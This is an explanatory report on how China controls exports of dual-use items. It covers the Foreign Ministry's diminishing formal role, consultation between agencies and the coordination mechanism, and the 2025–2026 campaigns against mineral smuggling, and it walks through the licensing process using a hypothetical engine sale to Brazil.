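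The MFA can help create arms control obligations, but it depends on other bodies to turn them into rules for companies. In May 1996 China pledged not to help foreign nuclear facilities that were outside international inspection. A government notice made that pledge policy a year later, and the nuclear export regulation followed in September 1997. China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but did not issue a missile export regulation until August 2002.

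The MFA also shares its diplomatic role on dual-use goods with MOFCOM. Under Article 7 of the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2024), the two ministries jointly take part in writing international rules on export controls, but MOFCOM is responsible for exchanges with other governments on dual-use controls. Article 38 also requires a Chinese company to tell MOFCOM if a foreign government asks to inspect its premises in connection with export controls. The company needs MOFCOM's consent to accept, even though such a request is also a diplomatic matter.

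The MFA's clearest role in domestic dual-use policy is helping to rate the risk of export destinations. Article 10 allows MOFCOM to assess the risk of exporting to a country together with "relevant national departments such as those for foreign affairs and customs". They may consider China's security and interests, its nonproliferation duties, its treaties, and binding Security Council resolutions. The MFA has expertise in all of these except perhaps China's security and interests, which other departments may see differently. MOFCOM can apply stricter controls to a risky destination, so the MFA's advice on one rating could affect many later applications. The Export Control Law also provides for risk ratings, but without mentioning the MFA.

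The MFA has a firmer role in reviewing individual applications for nuclear exports than for dual-use exports. The 2006 nuclear export regulation requires reviewers to consult the MFA on diplomatically important exports, but not to follow its advice. The MFA comes closest to making a formal decision when it joins the defense-industry agency and MOFCOM in suspending exports, but it cannot order a suspension alone.

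Under Article 22 of the nuclear regulation, a treaty prevails if it conflicts with the regulation, unless China has made a reservation. Officials may therefore need the MFA to interpret the treaty before they can tell whether the domestic rule applies. The 2024 dual-use regulation has no such clause, though it lists treaty duties among the reasons for control.

Under the Export Control Law, the arms export authorities review major arms sales together with "relevant departments", which the law does not name. They are not required to include the MFA, though the ministry would be an obvious choice because China has promised not to harm regional peace or interfere in a buyer's internal affairs through its arms sales.

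### Has the ministry lost influence?

The MFA's expertise was especially valuable when China had few written export rules. In Xu's account of that early system, the MFA interpreted international obligations but had no licensing power, and other bodies controlled the exports. The state nuclear company helped oversee its own industry's sales, so the MFA was probably the main advocate for China's commitments to other countries.

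Some evidence suggests that the ministry remained important in the following decade. Medeiros counted it among the main participants in export control in 2005. It had led the drafting of the Resolution 1540 report in 2004, and that report referred readers to the ministry's website for the full texts of China's export control regulations. The 2005 white paper also described the ministry as generally being involved when sensitive exports touched on foreign policy.

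The best evidence of a decline is in the dual-use rules. Under the State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Control of Nuclear Dual-Use* (1998), as revised in 2007, MOFCOM had to consult the MFA on applications that involved foreign policy. Exports that significantly affected foreign policy needed State Council approval. The 2024 regulation replaced these rules and dropped both references to foreign policy. MOFCOM now chooses which departments to consult, and it must send a case to the State Council only when the export significantly affects "national security and national interests". Diplomatic harm can count as harm to national interests, but someone now has to argue that it does.

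MOFCOM also probably depends less on outside expertise than it once did, because its export control bureau has its own security review unit. China's growing use of export controls in trade disputes has probably strengthened MOFCOM further, because trade officials understand supply chains and how restrictions affect Chinese companies. Knowledge of nonproliferation treaties matters less when officials write a rule on rare earths than when they review a shipment of centrifuge parts.

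But the same changes could give the MFA more to do, because a restriction aimed at one country is an act of foreign policy, whichever ministry signs it. The 2024 regulation leaves most of MOFCOM's partner agencies unnamed, but it names the foreign affairs department in Articles 7 and 10. This suggests the State Council wanted diplomats involved in setting policy, even though it removed the duty to consult them on particular licenses.

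The change in the regulation removed the MFA's guaranteed say in some dual-use cases, but the ministry keeps its formal role in nuclear exports, so the change does not show a general loss of influence. It is harder to judge how often MOFCOM still asks for the MFA's opinion, because consultations on licenses take place largely out of public view. Medeiros and Xu wrote before the 2024 regulation, so their work cannot show whether practice changed with it.

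### A lawful sale that would embarrass China

Suppose a Chinese company wants to sell surveillance drones to the border police of a country that is close to war with its neighbor. The drones are on the dual-use list. The buyer is genuine, its documents are in order, and no UN sanctions apply. But China is hosting peace talks between the two countries, and news of the sale would make China look biased toward the buyer.

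Even before the company applies, the MFA can urge MOFCOM to give the country a higher risk rating if the border dispute is already serious. MOFCOM could also ban exports of the drones to that country or to its border police, but Article 13 requires approval from the State Council, or from the State Council and the Central Military Commission (CMC).

Once the company applies, MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide, alone or with other departments. If it consults the MFA, the MFA can object that the sale would damage China's interests. The Export Control Law requires officials to consider national interests, the destination, the end user and China's commitments to other countries. MOFCOM could reasonably refuse the license on those grounds, though embarrassment is not a separate ground for refusal. It could also grant the license over the MFA's objection.

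If MOFCOM does not consult the MFA, diplomats may hear of a sale only from an embassy or a foreign government. They can still contact MOFCOM or ask the State Council to intervene. If the sale would significantly affect national interests, MOFCOM must seek higher approval, and the 45-day limit no longer applies. More senior officials would then have to settle the dispute between the ministries.

The MFA can also object after MOFCOM has issued the license, though an objection is much less useful once the drones have left China. If fighting breaks out, for example, the MFA can argue that the facts behind the approval have changed. Under Article 18 of the dual-use regulation, MOFCOM must tell the exporter to stop using the license if it finds a significant change in the factors it considered. It can revoke the license if the change poses a serious risk to national interests or international obligations.

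The MFA cannot stop the sale alone at any stage. If the goods were nuclear equipment, the reviewing bodies would have to consult it about the diplomatic effects, but could still approve the export. If the drones were military products, the arms export authorities would have to approve the proposal before the company signed a contract, giving diplomats an earlier chance to object. The State Council and the CMC would decide on a major arms sale.

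## How the bodies consult and who settles disagreements

When Chinese agencies disagree about a dual-use export, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) usually makes the final decision on the license. The State Council decides the most important questions, sometimes together with the Central Military Commission (CMC). A national coordination mechanism brings the agencies together on major matters, but the government has published little about how it works.

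If a company wants to ship infrared lenses made of the metal germanium to a German camera maker, MOFCOM may consult other agencies about the application. Police, customs and mining officials may also coordinate policy by agreeing on how to stop germanium from leaving the country illegally. But MOFCOM cannot ban all germanium exports to the United States on its own authority. It has to escalate the decision by asking the State Council, or the State Council and the CMC, to approve the ban.

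### Consultation on an application

The 2021 white paper by the State Council Information Office describes a standing consultation system for dual-use licenses with six members: MOFCOM, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), the industry ministry (MIIT), the defense-industry agency SASTIND, the China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) and the CMC's Equipment Development Department (EDD). In reviewing applications, they consider national security and interests, China's international obligations, the end user and the end use. The white paper doesn't explain whether all six see every application, or what happens if one of them objects.

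The 2024 dual-use regulation does not mention this system or oblige MOFCOM to consult the other five agencies, but the system has probably survived. The State Council's press release on the regulation, which the Japanese trade-control center CISTEC translated in *中国両用品目輸出管理条例に関する国務院プレスリリース及び商務部談話（QA形式）* (2024), presents the division of duties as a way to keep the existing arrangements stable.

The regulation has no voting rule and no veto, and it does not let an objecting agency force MOFCOM to send a case up for higher approval. A minister who loses the argument can presumably still take it to the premier.

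A dispute with the EDD is harder to settle, because the EDD answers to the CMC, not the premier. Article 3 of the regulation puts dual-use export control under the Communist Party's leadership. Xi Jinping leads both the Party and the CMC, so he or people acting for him would probably settle a serious deadlock.

### Expert advisers

Officials also get advice from outside specialists. The Export Control Law requires the authorities to set up an expert advisory mechanism, and the white paper describes a team with members from the dual-use, military and nuclear fields. The experts help write control lists, review applications, support enforcement and answer companies' questions.

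Much of this work is identifying goods that customs officers have stopped. Laboratory tests can show whether a lens contains germanium, but not whether the buyer will pass it on to an army. MOFCOM has to judge that, and the experts' opinion does not bind it.

Under the State Council's regulation, experts must be impartial and keep secrets. Those who break the rules face public criticism and, in serious cases, lose their right to advise. The regulation doesn't require MOFCOM to publish the experts' names or opinions, so an exporter may never learn whose advice led to a refusal. The experts may make MOFCOM less dependent on its partner agencies, since the ministry can ask a nuclear engineer about a pump without asking the CAEA.

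### The coordination mechanism

Article 5 of the Export Control Law provides for the coordination mechanism. Article 4 of the 2024 regulation calls it the National Mechanism for Coordinating Export Controls and gives it the larger role of organizing and guiding all dual-use export control work, as well as coordinating major matters. On paper, MOFCOM therefore does its daily work under the mechanism's guidance.

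Neither text names the chair or the members, or says where the mechanism's office sits, and the government does not seem to have published this information elsewhere. The chair's identity matters a good deal because the commerce minister has no authority over other ministers and could only try to persuade them, whereas a vice premier could settle many of their disputes.

The office is probably inside MOFCOM. MOFCOM's website carried notices of the office's meetings in May 2025, and a MOFCOM spokesperson explained the office's decisions in answers on the Huanqiu news site. This evidence is indirect, since a ministry can speak for a body it does not house.

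The government has been more open about a newer body. *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a coordination mechanism for supply chains that the State Council leads and whose members include the MFA and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). According to SIPRI, the regulation behind it, adopted in April 2026, allows China to use export controls as countermeasures against foreign entities. A retaliatory export control could therefore involve both mechanisms.

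### What needs approval from above

The table shows who must approve the main decisions on dual-use items under the 2024 regulation. The regulation contains no criteria for when the CMC must also approve.

| Decision | Who prepares it | Higher approval |
|---|---|---|
| Major export control policy | MOFCOM with other departments | State Council, or State Council and CMC |
| Temporary control on an unlisted item | MOFCOM | State Council, or State Council and CMC |
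| Ban on exporting an item, either altogether or to a particular country, organization or person | MOFCOM with other departments | State Council, or State Council and CMC |
| License for an export with a significant impact on national security and interests | MOFCOM with other departments | State Council, or State Council and CMC |
| Change to the permanent control list | MOFCOM with other departments | None expressly required, unless it counts as major policy |
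| Placing a foreign company on the control list for importers and end users | MOFCOM | None expressly required |

A temporary control lets the government act before it has decided whether an item belongs on the permanent list. The government can extend the two-year period at most twice, for a maximum of six years. It must review the control before each period ends, then drop it, extend it or move the item to the permanent list. The limit on extensions is new, as the law firm CMS's *China Issues New Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2024) points out, because the 2020 law did not set one. Article 12 of the regulation does not say whether an extension needs new approval from a higher authority.

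Temporary controls need higher-level approval, although permanent ones may not. In practice, important changes to the permanent list also seem to go to a higher level for approval, as the drone rules of October 2026 did.

MOFCOM also has two ways to block trade with a foreign company. It can ban exports to the company under Article 13, with approval from a higher authority. Or it can decide under Article 28 that the company may endanger China's security and interests, put it on the control list for importers and end users, and prohibit dual-use trade with it. The effect on the company is much the same, but Article 28 doesn't expressly require anyone else's consent, so MOFCOM has more freedom to act against a company than against a country.

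Export bans on a whole country can involve many agencies even when the main decision comes from outside China. In Announcement No. 9 of 2017, MOFCOM, MIIT, SASTIND, the CAEA and customs jointly banned a further list of exports to North Korea to carry out a UN Security Council resolution. The list ranged from rocket turbopumps to decoys for evading missile defenses. No military body signed the announcement, although the EDD already existed and much of the list concerned missiles. The Security Council had already settled the policy, so the agencies mainly had to turn it into a list that exporters and customs officers could use.

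The EDD did sign Announcement No. 21 of 2024, with MOFCOM and customs, which controls tools and software for making aerospace parts and gas turbines, and a very strong polyethylene fiber used in bulletproof helmets and plates. China was not carrying out a UN resolution, so the agencies had to decide for themselves which products were too useful to foreign armies. This may be why the military took part openly.

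### The minerals campaign of 2025

A campaign against mineral smuggling gives the best public view of the coordination mechanism. China had tightened export controls on gallium, germanium, antimony, tungsten and several rare earths, and officials said foreign buyers were working with Chinese smugglers to get around them. Some shipments went through third countries.

The mechanism's office opened the campaign on May 9, 2025, with a meeting in Shenzhen. According to a translated MOFCOM notice, *The Office of the National Export Control Coordination Mechanism has deployed* (2025), the meeting included MOFCOM, the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of State Security, customs, the State Post Bureau, the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (the highest prosecutor's office) and other departments. The court and the procuratorate do not belong to the State Council or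 the CMC, so the office included bodies outside the departments that the mechanism coordinates under Article 5.

Three days later the office met in Changsha, in the mining province of Hunan, with a different group. The notice *Meeting on Strengthening the Deployment of Full-Chain Management and Control* (2025) lists ten central bodies:

- MOFCOM, MIIT and customs
- the public security, state security, natural resources and transport ministries
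- the State Post Bureau, the market regulator and the commission that supervises state-owned companies

Officials from seven provinces also attended: Inner Mongolia, Jiangxi, Hunan, Guangdong, Guangxi, Guizhou and Yunnan. At the meeting, the central departments were told to supervise minerals at every stage from the mine to the port, and local governments were told to find every company involved and keep records on each.

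Only MOFCOM and MIIT are on both the Changsha list and the white paper's list of six agencies consulted on licenses. Neither notice names the MFA, SASTIND, the CAEA or the EDD. The mechanism's office seems to call in whichever bodies a problem requires, and stopping smuggling takes police and postal inspectors more than diplomats.

The office held a follow-up meeting on July 19, attended by the seven bodies named at the Shenzhen meeting. 莊, writing for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes and citing Bloomberg, reports that participants reviewed recent cases of false customs declarations and shipments through third countries. 莊 also reports that China's state security ministry had recently accused a foreign intelligence service of trying to get controlled rare earths by mail, which helps explain why the post office attended.

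The campaign left some coordination questions unresolved. A MOFCOM spokesperson said the authorities would set up a joint law enforcement coordination center for dual-use exports, CGTN (2025) reported in July. The plan suggests that occasional meetings had not been enough to keep the police, customs and MOFCOM working together.

Enforcement continued into 2026. In January the national prosecutors' office told chief prosecutors to crack down harshly on mineral smuggling, according to Xinhua's *China's top procuratorate urges strong stance on serious economic crimes* (2026). *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes several later cases. In May Dalian authorities detained two Japanese employees of a Japanese company on suspicion of smuggling goods reportedly related to rare earths. In June a Chinese optics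 company disclosed that the anti-smuggling bureau of Shanghai customs had taken compulsory measures against its chairman. Customs suspected the company of declaring lenses containing germanium as ordinary glass, and reportedly reviewed about three years of its export records.

These cases fit the campaign's priorities and show customs, prosecutors and MOFCOM working toward the same goal, but the coordination office may not have chosen the targets. Customs had its own reasons to pursue false declarations, which were illegal before the campaign began.

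### Suspending controls on exports to the United States

Cases involving the United States show more clearly how high in the government a decision can go. In October 2025, MOFCOM announced controls on certain rare earth items that foreign companies trade outside China. According to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, MOFCOM was using its power over such trade under Article 49 of the dual-use regulation for the first time, and the State Council had approved the measure. Soon afterward, Xi and President Trump reached an agreement, and China suspended the measure for a year.

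In November 2025 China also suspended a clause of MOFCOM's Announcement No. 46 of 2024. The clause had generally banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and required stricter checks on graphite. A separate clause, which bans dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes, stayed in force.

Three days before the suspension was due to end on November 27, 2026, MOFCOM extended it to January 27, 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ministry did this "upon approval", but does not identify who gave it. Since a ban on exports to a country needs approval from above, lifting one probably does too. The phrase therefore shows that MOFCOM did not decide alone, but not whether the military had a say.

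On November 9, MOFCOM had already extended another suspension, that of its measures against 16 American entities on its control list. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) doesn't mention higher-level approval, which fits MOFCOM's power to manage that list itself. A spokesperson said the extension carried out what the two governments had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. MOFCOM may have had the legal power to make one of the two extensions alone, but both last two months, which suggests that one political decision lay behind them.

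Exporters still need licenses during the suspensions. MOFCOM applies its ordinary rules to applications to supply the 16 entities, and germanium remains on the dual-use list for every destination. A suspension replaces a near-certain refusal with a case-by-case review, so officials can delay or refuse a shipment without ending the truce.

China also added new restrictions during the truce. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense updated its list of Chinese companies it may not do business with. China responded by putting ten American entities on its export control list, including the rare earth miners MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Its finance ministry also restricted government purchases of products made by 46 American companies, according to Morgan Lewis. MOFCOM has no authority over the finance ministry, so someone above both may well have coordinated the response.

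### Talks with other governments

MOFCOM also discusses export controls with foreign governments outside these trade talks. The 2021 white paper reports regular contact with other countries' export control authorities and several seminars with the United States on identifying controlled goods. China has agreements with Russia and several other countries to issue each other end-user and end-use certificates.

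According to the white paper, China also holds consultations on strategic security, arms control and nonproliferation with more than ten countries, at the level of vice ministers or department heads. The subjects suggest that the MFA leads these consultations. The MFA can therefore discuss missile proliferation with a government while MOFCOM discusses licenses with it, so the two ministries need to agree on what China can promise.

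Checking end users is one subject for such talks. Chinese officials have inspected buyers of controlled chemicals in Germany, Spain, South Korea and Japan. Foreign governments need MOFCOM's consent to inspect a company in China.

MOFCOM called for more of these exchanges, both bilateral and multilateral, at the national export control work conference on April 9 and 10, 2025, according to Global Times' *China holds national export control work conference to improve system* (2025). Days earlier, China had put controls on seven types of rare earths, which gave foreign governments much more to ask about. Dialogue between officials can clear up what documents a license needs, but the suspensions of 2025 and 2026 came from talks between national leaders and trade negotiators.

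### Central direction or bargaining between agencies

One interpretation is that the leadership directs a unified system. Qiao-Franco and colleagues argue that China's recent controls come from a regime the government spent a decade building, rather than from ad hoc reactions. Jamestown Foundation's *Trade Talks, Real Moves* describes the meetings of May 2025 as tightly choreographed and notes that the Changsha meeting took place on the day China and the United States published a joint statement on trade. However, the Jamestown analysis relies heavily on official notices and state media, which would probably present the agencies as united even if they had disagreed.

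The other possibility is that separate bureaucracies bargain over each case. *Charting China's Export Controls* (2025), from the American research institute NBR, describes several lead agencies that work with advisory agencies on control lists and licenses. It calls the system historically piecemeal and its administration poorly understood. Bargaining is quite possible in such a system, but the division of labor is not evidence that the agencies disagree.

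European companies surveyed in 2025 reported long waits and unclear procedures, according to SIPRI, but this doesn't show that agencies were arguing over applications. A shortage of staff during a rapid expansion of controls, or a deliberate decision to keep foreign buyers waiting, could also cause such delays.

Central direction explains the most prominent decisions better than bargaining does. MOFCOM could not have ordered the police, the prosecutors and seven provinces into a campaign by itself, and the suspensions followed the timetable of trade talks with Washington. Bargaining seems more likely over ordinary licenses, because the leadership has no time to consider every shipment of valves and the regulation lets MOFCOM decide whom to consult. However, MOFCOM may decide most of these cases alone.

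License records could help show whether the center directs the system or the agencies bargain. Suppose the leadership decides to ease exports to the United States. If the center directs the system, approvals should rise at about the same time for missile-related parts, which MOFCOM has reviewed with SASTIND and the EDD, and for encryption products, which it has reviewed with the State Cryptography Administration. If the agencies bargain, approvals might rise quickly for one group and hardly at all for the other. Because some goods always take longer to assess, it would be best to compare each group with its own earlier record. Exporters and their foreign customers could collect much of this information, since they know the application dates and the outcomes.

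## A dual-use license from application to customs release

A Chinese company that wants to export a dual-use item must determine whether it needs a license, collect documents from the foreign buyer, apply to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and show the license to customs. MOFCOM normally has 45 working days to decide, but several common steps in the review don't count toward that limit. Suppose Lark Engines, an invented company in the port city of Ningbo, wants to sell 40 small engines to a Brazilian maker of crop-spraying drones.

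### Classifying the engine

Lark itself has to classify the engine. Under Article 14 of the State Council's 2024 regulation on dual-use items, exporters are to judge a product by its performance, main uses and other relevant characteristics. In practice, Lark's engineers compare the engine with the technical entries on the control list and in any temporary controls.

The engine's customs code is a weaker guide. An item on the control list needs a license whatever its code, and because customs codes sort goods mainly for tariffs and statistics, a controlled engine and an uncontrolled one can share a code. MOFCOM and customs publish a yearly catalogue that matches dual-use items with codes. The 2026 edition extensively updated the codes for drones, according to China Briefing's *Dual Use Item and Technology Catalogue 2025vs2026 Comparison* (2026). A company that relied on last year's codes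 could easily miss a change.

A company that asks MOFCOM to classify a product must describe its performance and main uses and explain why it is unsure. MOFCOM must reply "in a timely fashion", but the regulation sets no number of days, so Lark would be wise to request a classification before it promises a delivery date. CISTEC reported in April 2025 that a government website also has a search tool for checking products against the control list.

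### Papers from the buyer

For an ordinary license, Article 16 requires a copy of the contract, a technical description or test report, documents certifying the end user and end use, and identification for the company's legal representative, main manager and agent. MOFCOM can ask for more documents.

*Navigating China's export control license application*, a guide for businesses from the Canadian government's Trade Commissioner Service, also lists a statement in which the importer and end user affirm that their purpose is neither military nor related to weapons proliferation. Both this statement and the end-user certificate need Chinese translations. The guide stresses that the Chinese exporter must apply, not the foreign buyer. The Brazilian company still has to supply much of the evidence.

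MOFCOM may also want the buyer's government to issue or certify the end-user documents. This could take a while, and neither Lark nor its customer controls how long the Brazilian ministry takes.

The end user must promise not to change the use of the engines or pass them to anyone else without MOFCOM's permission. MOFCOM can check on this, including by visiting the end user. If it cannot verify the end use because a buyer won't cooperate or fails to supply proof in time, it can put the buyer on a watchlist. It added 20 Japanese entities in February 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *China updates export control list including 20 Japanese entities* (2026).

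Exporters can still sell to a company on the watchlist, but only with a separate license for each export. They have to submit a risk assessment of the buyer and promise to follow the export control rules, and MOFCOM's 45-day limit doesn't apply. The control list for importers and end users is stricter and generally rules out trade in the items concerned.

After it gets the license, Lark must report on the shipping, arrival, installation and use of the engines. If it finds that the buyer has changed or may change the end use, or that someone forged the certificate, it must stop exporting and tell MOFCOM. It must also keep the contract, invoices, correspondence and end-user papers for at least five years.

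### Filing and review

Lark files the application on MOFCOM's online platform and pays no fee. The regulation also allows paper applications, but a guide that MOFCOM published on March 28, 2025 makes electronic filing the norm, according to CISTEC. The guide explains how to fill in the form and answers 66 common questions.

The local commerce office has a limited role. Article 4 of the regulation lets MOFCOM entrust provincial commerce departments with export control work but doesn't specify the tasks. Under draft license measures that MOFCOM published in September 2025, in CISTEC's translation, MOFCOM approves the export and sends the data to an issuing office, which produces the license. The draft lists MOFCOM's own license bureau and 37 local offices as issuing offices, including one in Ningbo. The Ningbo office might therefore issue Lark's license, but it could not approve the sale. If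 an office issued a license beyond its authority, the license would be void.

Whether MOFCOM reviews the application alone or with other departments, Article 13 of the Export Control Law tells the reviewers to weigh these factors:

- China's national security and interests
- its international obligations and commitments
- the type of export
- the sensitivity of the item
- the destination country or region
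- the end user and end use
- the exporter's credit record
- any other factor in laws or administrative regulations

The law does not weight the factors or guarantee a license to a company that does well on most of them. Lark's application looks fairly strong on the destination and the stated use, but weaker on the item, because farm drones also have military uses. The reviewers would probably want to know whether the Brazilian company really makes farm drones, whether it makes enough of them to need 40 engines, and whether it also supplies an army.

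If MOFCOM approves, the license sets out the scope, conditions and period of the export. If it refuses, it must notify Lark in writing.

### What the 45 working days leave out

Forty-five working days is nine weeks if there are no public holidays. The period starts when MOFCOM accepts the application, which may be later than when Lark first submits it.

Under Article 17, time spent on technical identification of the item, expert advice, and on-site checks of the exporter or end user does not count toward the deadline. These are the steps a difficult application is most likely to need. Exports that need approval from the State Council, with or without the Central Military Commission (CMC), have no deadline.

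A company could therefore wait six months without MOFCOM breaking the rule. The limit is a reasonable guide for a routine sale to a known buyer, but a poor one for a new customer or an unusual product.

There is little evidence on actual waiting times. SIPRI reported in 2025 that European companies had complained of long waits, but controls on minerals were expanding rapidly that year, and applications for drone engines may have been processed faster or slower. Companies may also count from the day they sent their first document, while the legal limit runs from acceptance. Checking fairly whether MOFCOM keeps to its limit would require each application's acceptance date, decision date and the length of every pause.

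### Single licenses, general licenses and export certificates

The regulation provides three kinds of permission. The table compares them under Articles 15, 16, 19 and 20.

| | Single license | General license | Export certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One export of a specific item to one end user | Repeated exports of specific items to one or more end users | One export in a situation that the rules treat as low-risk |
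| Validity | Up to one year; ends once the export is complete | Up to three years | No general period in the regulation; a new registration before each export |
| Eligibility | Any exporter | Exporters with a working compliance program, a record of exporting the items, and fairly stable sales channels and end users | Exporters whose shipment fits a listed situation, such as a repair or an exhibition |
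| Procedure | Full application and review | Full application, plus reports on compliance, past licenses, channels and end users | Registration with MOFCOM, without a full license review |

Lark needs a single license because the Brazilian company is a new customer. After several years of regular sales, Lark might qualify for a general license, so it would not have to apply separately for each order.

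Some exporters can use neither the general license nor the certificate. Article 20 excludes companies with criminal penalties for dual-use export violations, and those with serious administrative penalties in the past five years. It also excludes wholly foreign-owned companies in China whose owner is on MOFCOM's control list.

Under Article 19, whether an exporter can use an export certificate depends on the reason for the shipment, not its size, although the Canadian guide describes certificates as suitable for "low-risk or low-volume exports". Lark could not use a certificate to sell even one engine, but if the Brazilian buyer sent an engine back to Ningbo for repair, Lark could use one to return it to the same buyer within a reasonable time. Certificates also cover goods coming home from exhibitions abroad and civil aircraft parts going abroad for maintenance.

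Two years after the regulation took effect, MOFCOM is still putting the certificate into practice. In October 2026 it asked for comments on certificate rules for civil aviation, which an official described as the first use of the system, according to Xinhua. Airlines, repair companies and aircraft makers would register a shipment and receive the certificate automatically. Specialist traders in aircraft parts would need average annual turnover of at least 2 billion yuan to qualify. Under rules from 2006, aviation companies could already clear customs repeatedly with a yearly permit, so the main gain for them is less paperwork.

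The draft could also apply to drones that leave China for exhibitions, demonstrations or international rescue work. Six days after the official's comments appeared, the new drone rules let exporters register shipments of certain shorter-endurance drones instead of applying for a license. Drones may therefore have replaced aircraft parts as the first real test of the certificate.

### When an unlisted item needs a license

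Under the catch-all rule in Article 12 of the Export Control Law, an exporter needs a license even for an unlisted item if it knows, should know or has heard from the authorities of a risk to national security and interests, or of a link to weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. Suppose Lark also makes a weaker engine that is on no list. If a customer asks Lark to adapt it for a drone that spreads chemical agents, Lark clearly knows enough to need a license. If the customer only refuses to name the final user and wants delivery to a freight warehouse in a third country, it is less clear what Lark should know. Ignoring warning signs is risky because the rule can still apply to a company that should have known but never asked.

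The risk to "national security and interests" is the hardest to judge. An engineer can recognize a missile part, but an exporter has no reliable way to tell whether the government would consider an ordinary sale harmful to China's interests. This uncertainty gives MOFCOM considerable discretion and gives cautious companies a reason to ask the ministry before exporting.

An exporter in this position must apply to MOFCOM, which can still approve the sale. If MOFCOM learns of the risk before the exporter does, it must promptly notify customs, and customs must hold any goods not yet released. An exporter that discovers the problem must report it, take the measures MOFCOM requires to limit the harm, and cooperate with the investigation.

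In practice, this duty probably depends heavily on exporters' honesty and on what the authorities find out themselves, because customs has little reason to stop an ordinary engine if nobody has told it about the buyer.

### What customs checks

Customs officers check that a shipment of dual-use goods has a license, but they do not repeat MOFCOM's review. Article 21 forbids them to release the goods without a license. They can also stop a shipment that an exporter has declared as ordinary goods.

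Since April 2026, the export declaration has included two new fields, one for a code identifying prohibited or restricted goods and one for details relevant to the controls. Customs added them in Announcement No. 40 of April 15. The Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center explains that exporters need to fill them in only when export control rules require it. If the customs code of the goods is linked to possible controls, the system shows a prompt, and the exporter picks the right identification code from a menu. The change also covers low-value express shipments.

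The prompt partly makes up for the weakness of customs codes, because the exporter now has to say which of the goods under a shared code it is shipping. Lark's export clerk therefore needs to know the engine's specifications, and probably the end user and end use. The fields may also make it harder for a company to claim later that it had never thought about export controls.

If an exporter shows no license and customs has evidence that the goods may be dual-use items, customs must question the shipment. The current procedure is in Announcement No. 52 of 2026, which MOFCOM and customs issued on October 19:

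1. Customs sends the exporter a formal notice and holds the goods.
2. The exporter has seven working days to supply the declaration, contract, invoice, transport papers and technical documents, and to explain why it believes the goods need no license.
3. Customs has 15 working days from receiving the complete file to make its own finding or ask MOFCOM to identify the goods.
4. MOFCOM consults experts and, if necessary, sends the goods for testing. It has 15 working days from receiving complete materials to reach a conclusion.
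5. Customs clears the goods if they are not dual-use items. If they are, it handles the case under the export control rules.

The three periods add up to 37 working days, but laboratory tests and the time for supplying extra documents don't count toward the limits on customs and MOFCOM. Major or difficult cases are exempt from those two limits. Under the announcement, an exporter whose goods are held up can ask customs to clear unrelated goods from the same declaration separately. The procedure also serves as a guide for online sales, travelers' luggage, mail and express parcels.

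The two 15-day limits are an improvement for exporters. SMM's *Directorate General of Customs and Excise Optimizes Customs Inquiry Work* (2025) reproduces the previous procedure, which gave the exporter seven working days but set no deadline for customs or MOFCOM. The goods stayed at the port in the meantime, as they still do.

Customs has considerable power even though it doesn't grant licenses. It can delay an uncontrolled shipment for weeks if it has some evidence for its suspicion. But it has to decide on the goods itself or refer them to MOFCOM, and if it refers them, it must follow MOFCOM's conclusion.

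### The draft license measures of 2025

MOFCOM's draft measures, open for comment from September 16 to October 16, 2025, would replace the 2005 rules on license documents. Under the best-known provision, "one license per batch", each license is normally valid for a single customs declaration (MLex, *China's Mofcom seeks feedback on draft regulations on dual-use export licenses*, 2025).

MOFCOM had not adopted the draft by December 31, 2025, when its 2026 catalogue still cited the 2005 measures as a legal basis. A January 2026 review by the law firm Han Kun also listed the new measures as a draft. Their status since then is less certain, because the index of MOFCOM's gazette up to May 2026 lists one MOFCOM decree, the usual form for such rules, without giving its subject. Without a published final version, exporters should treat the draft's provisions as proposals.

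The 2024 regulation already limits a single license to one export, so the draft's batch rule would change less than it seems to. CISTEC's comparison of the draft with the 2005 measures does not list the rule as a change. The draft mainly explains how to handle deliveries in several lots. An exporter would request a separate license for each lot when it first applied, up to 12. Customs could also count several declarations made on the same day against one license if they covered the same product and contract.

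Other provisions would affect exporters more directly:

- A license could be extended once, and the exporter would have to ask at least 20 working days before it expired.
- Bulk goods could exceed the licensed quantity by up to 5 percent.
- Issuing offices would check every month how exporters were using their licenses, where the 2005 measures only require regular checks.
- A shipment whose item, destination, end user or end use differed from the license would count as an export without a license.

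Article 39 of the 2024 regulation already applies the same penalty clause to exports without a license and exports outside a license's terms, so the last provision is less severe than it sounds. The draft's main effect would be to remove an argument that a company with the wrong license was in a better legal position than a company with none.

The draft would also require a license for a listed item even if the yearly catalogue gave no customs code for it. Customs' tariff classification of goods would not determine whether they were dual-use items.

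### Forty engines for Brazil

Suppose Lark's engine matches an entry on the control list, and MOFCOM accepts the application on Monday, October 26, 2026. If the next day is the first working day, the count runs as follows, with no weekday public holidays in this period.

| Date | Working days since acceptance | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| October 26, 2026 | 0 | MOFCOM accepts the application |
| November 9 | 10 | Review continues |
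| December 7 | 30 | Review continues |
| December 28 | 45 | Last day for an ordinary decision |

If MOFCOM approves the sale on December 28, Lark can collect the license, fill in the export declaration and ship the engines. A single license lasts at most a year, and Lark can use it only for this buyer. If the Brazilian company wanted four deliveries of ten engines, Lark would have to request four licenses at the start under the draft measures.

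If MOFCOM spends ten working days consulting experts in November, those days don't count toward the deadline, and the last day for a decision moves to January 12, 2027, assuming New Year's Day is the only weekday holiday.

#### A new end user

Now suppose the license arrives on December 28, but the Brazilian buyer cancels and a company in Chile takes over the order. The end user is a key element of the license, so Lark must stop the export, return the license and apply again. If MOFCOM accepted the new application on January 11, the deadline would fall in the second half of March, because the Spring Festival holiday doesn't count. For a minor change, Lark would keep the old license but could not use it while MOFCOM took up to 20 working days to decide.

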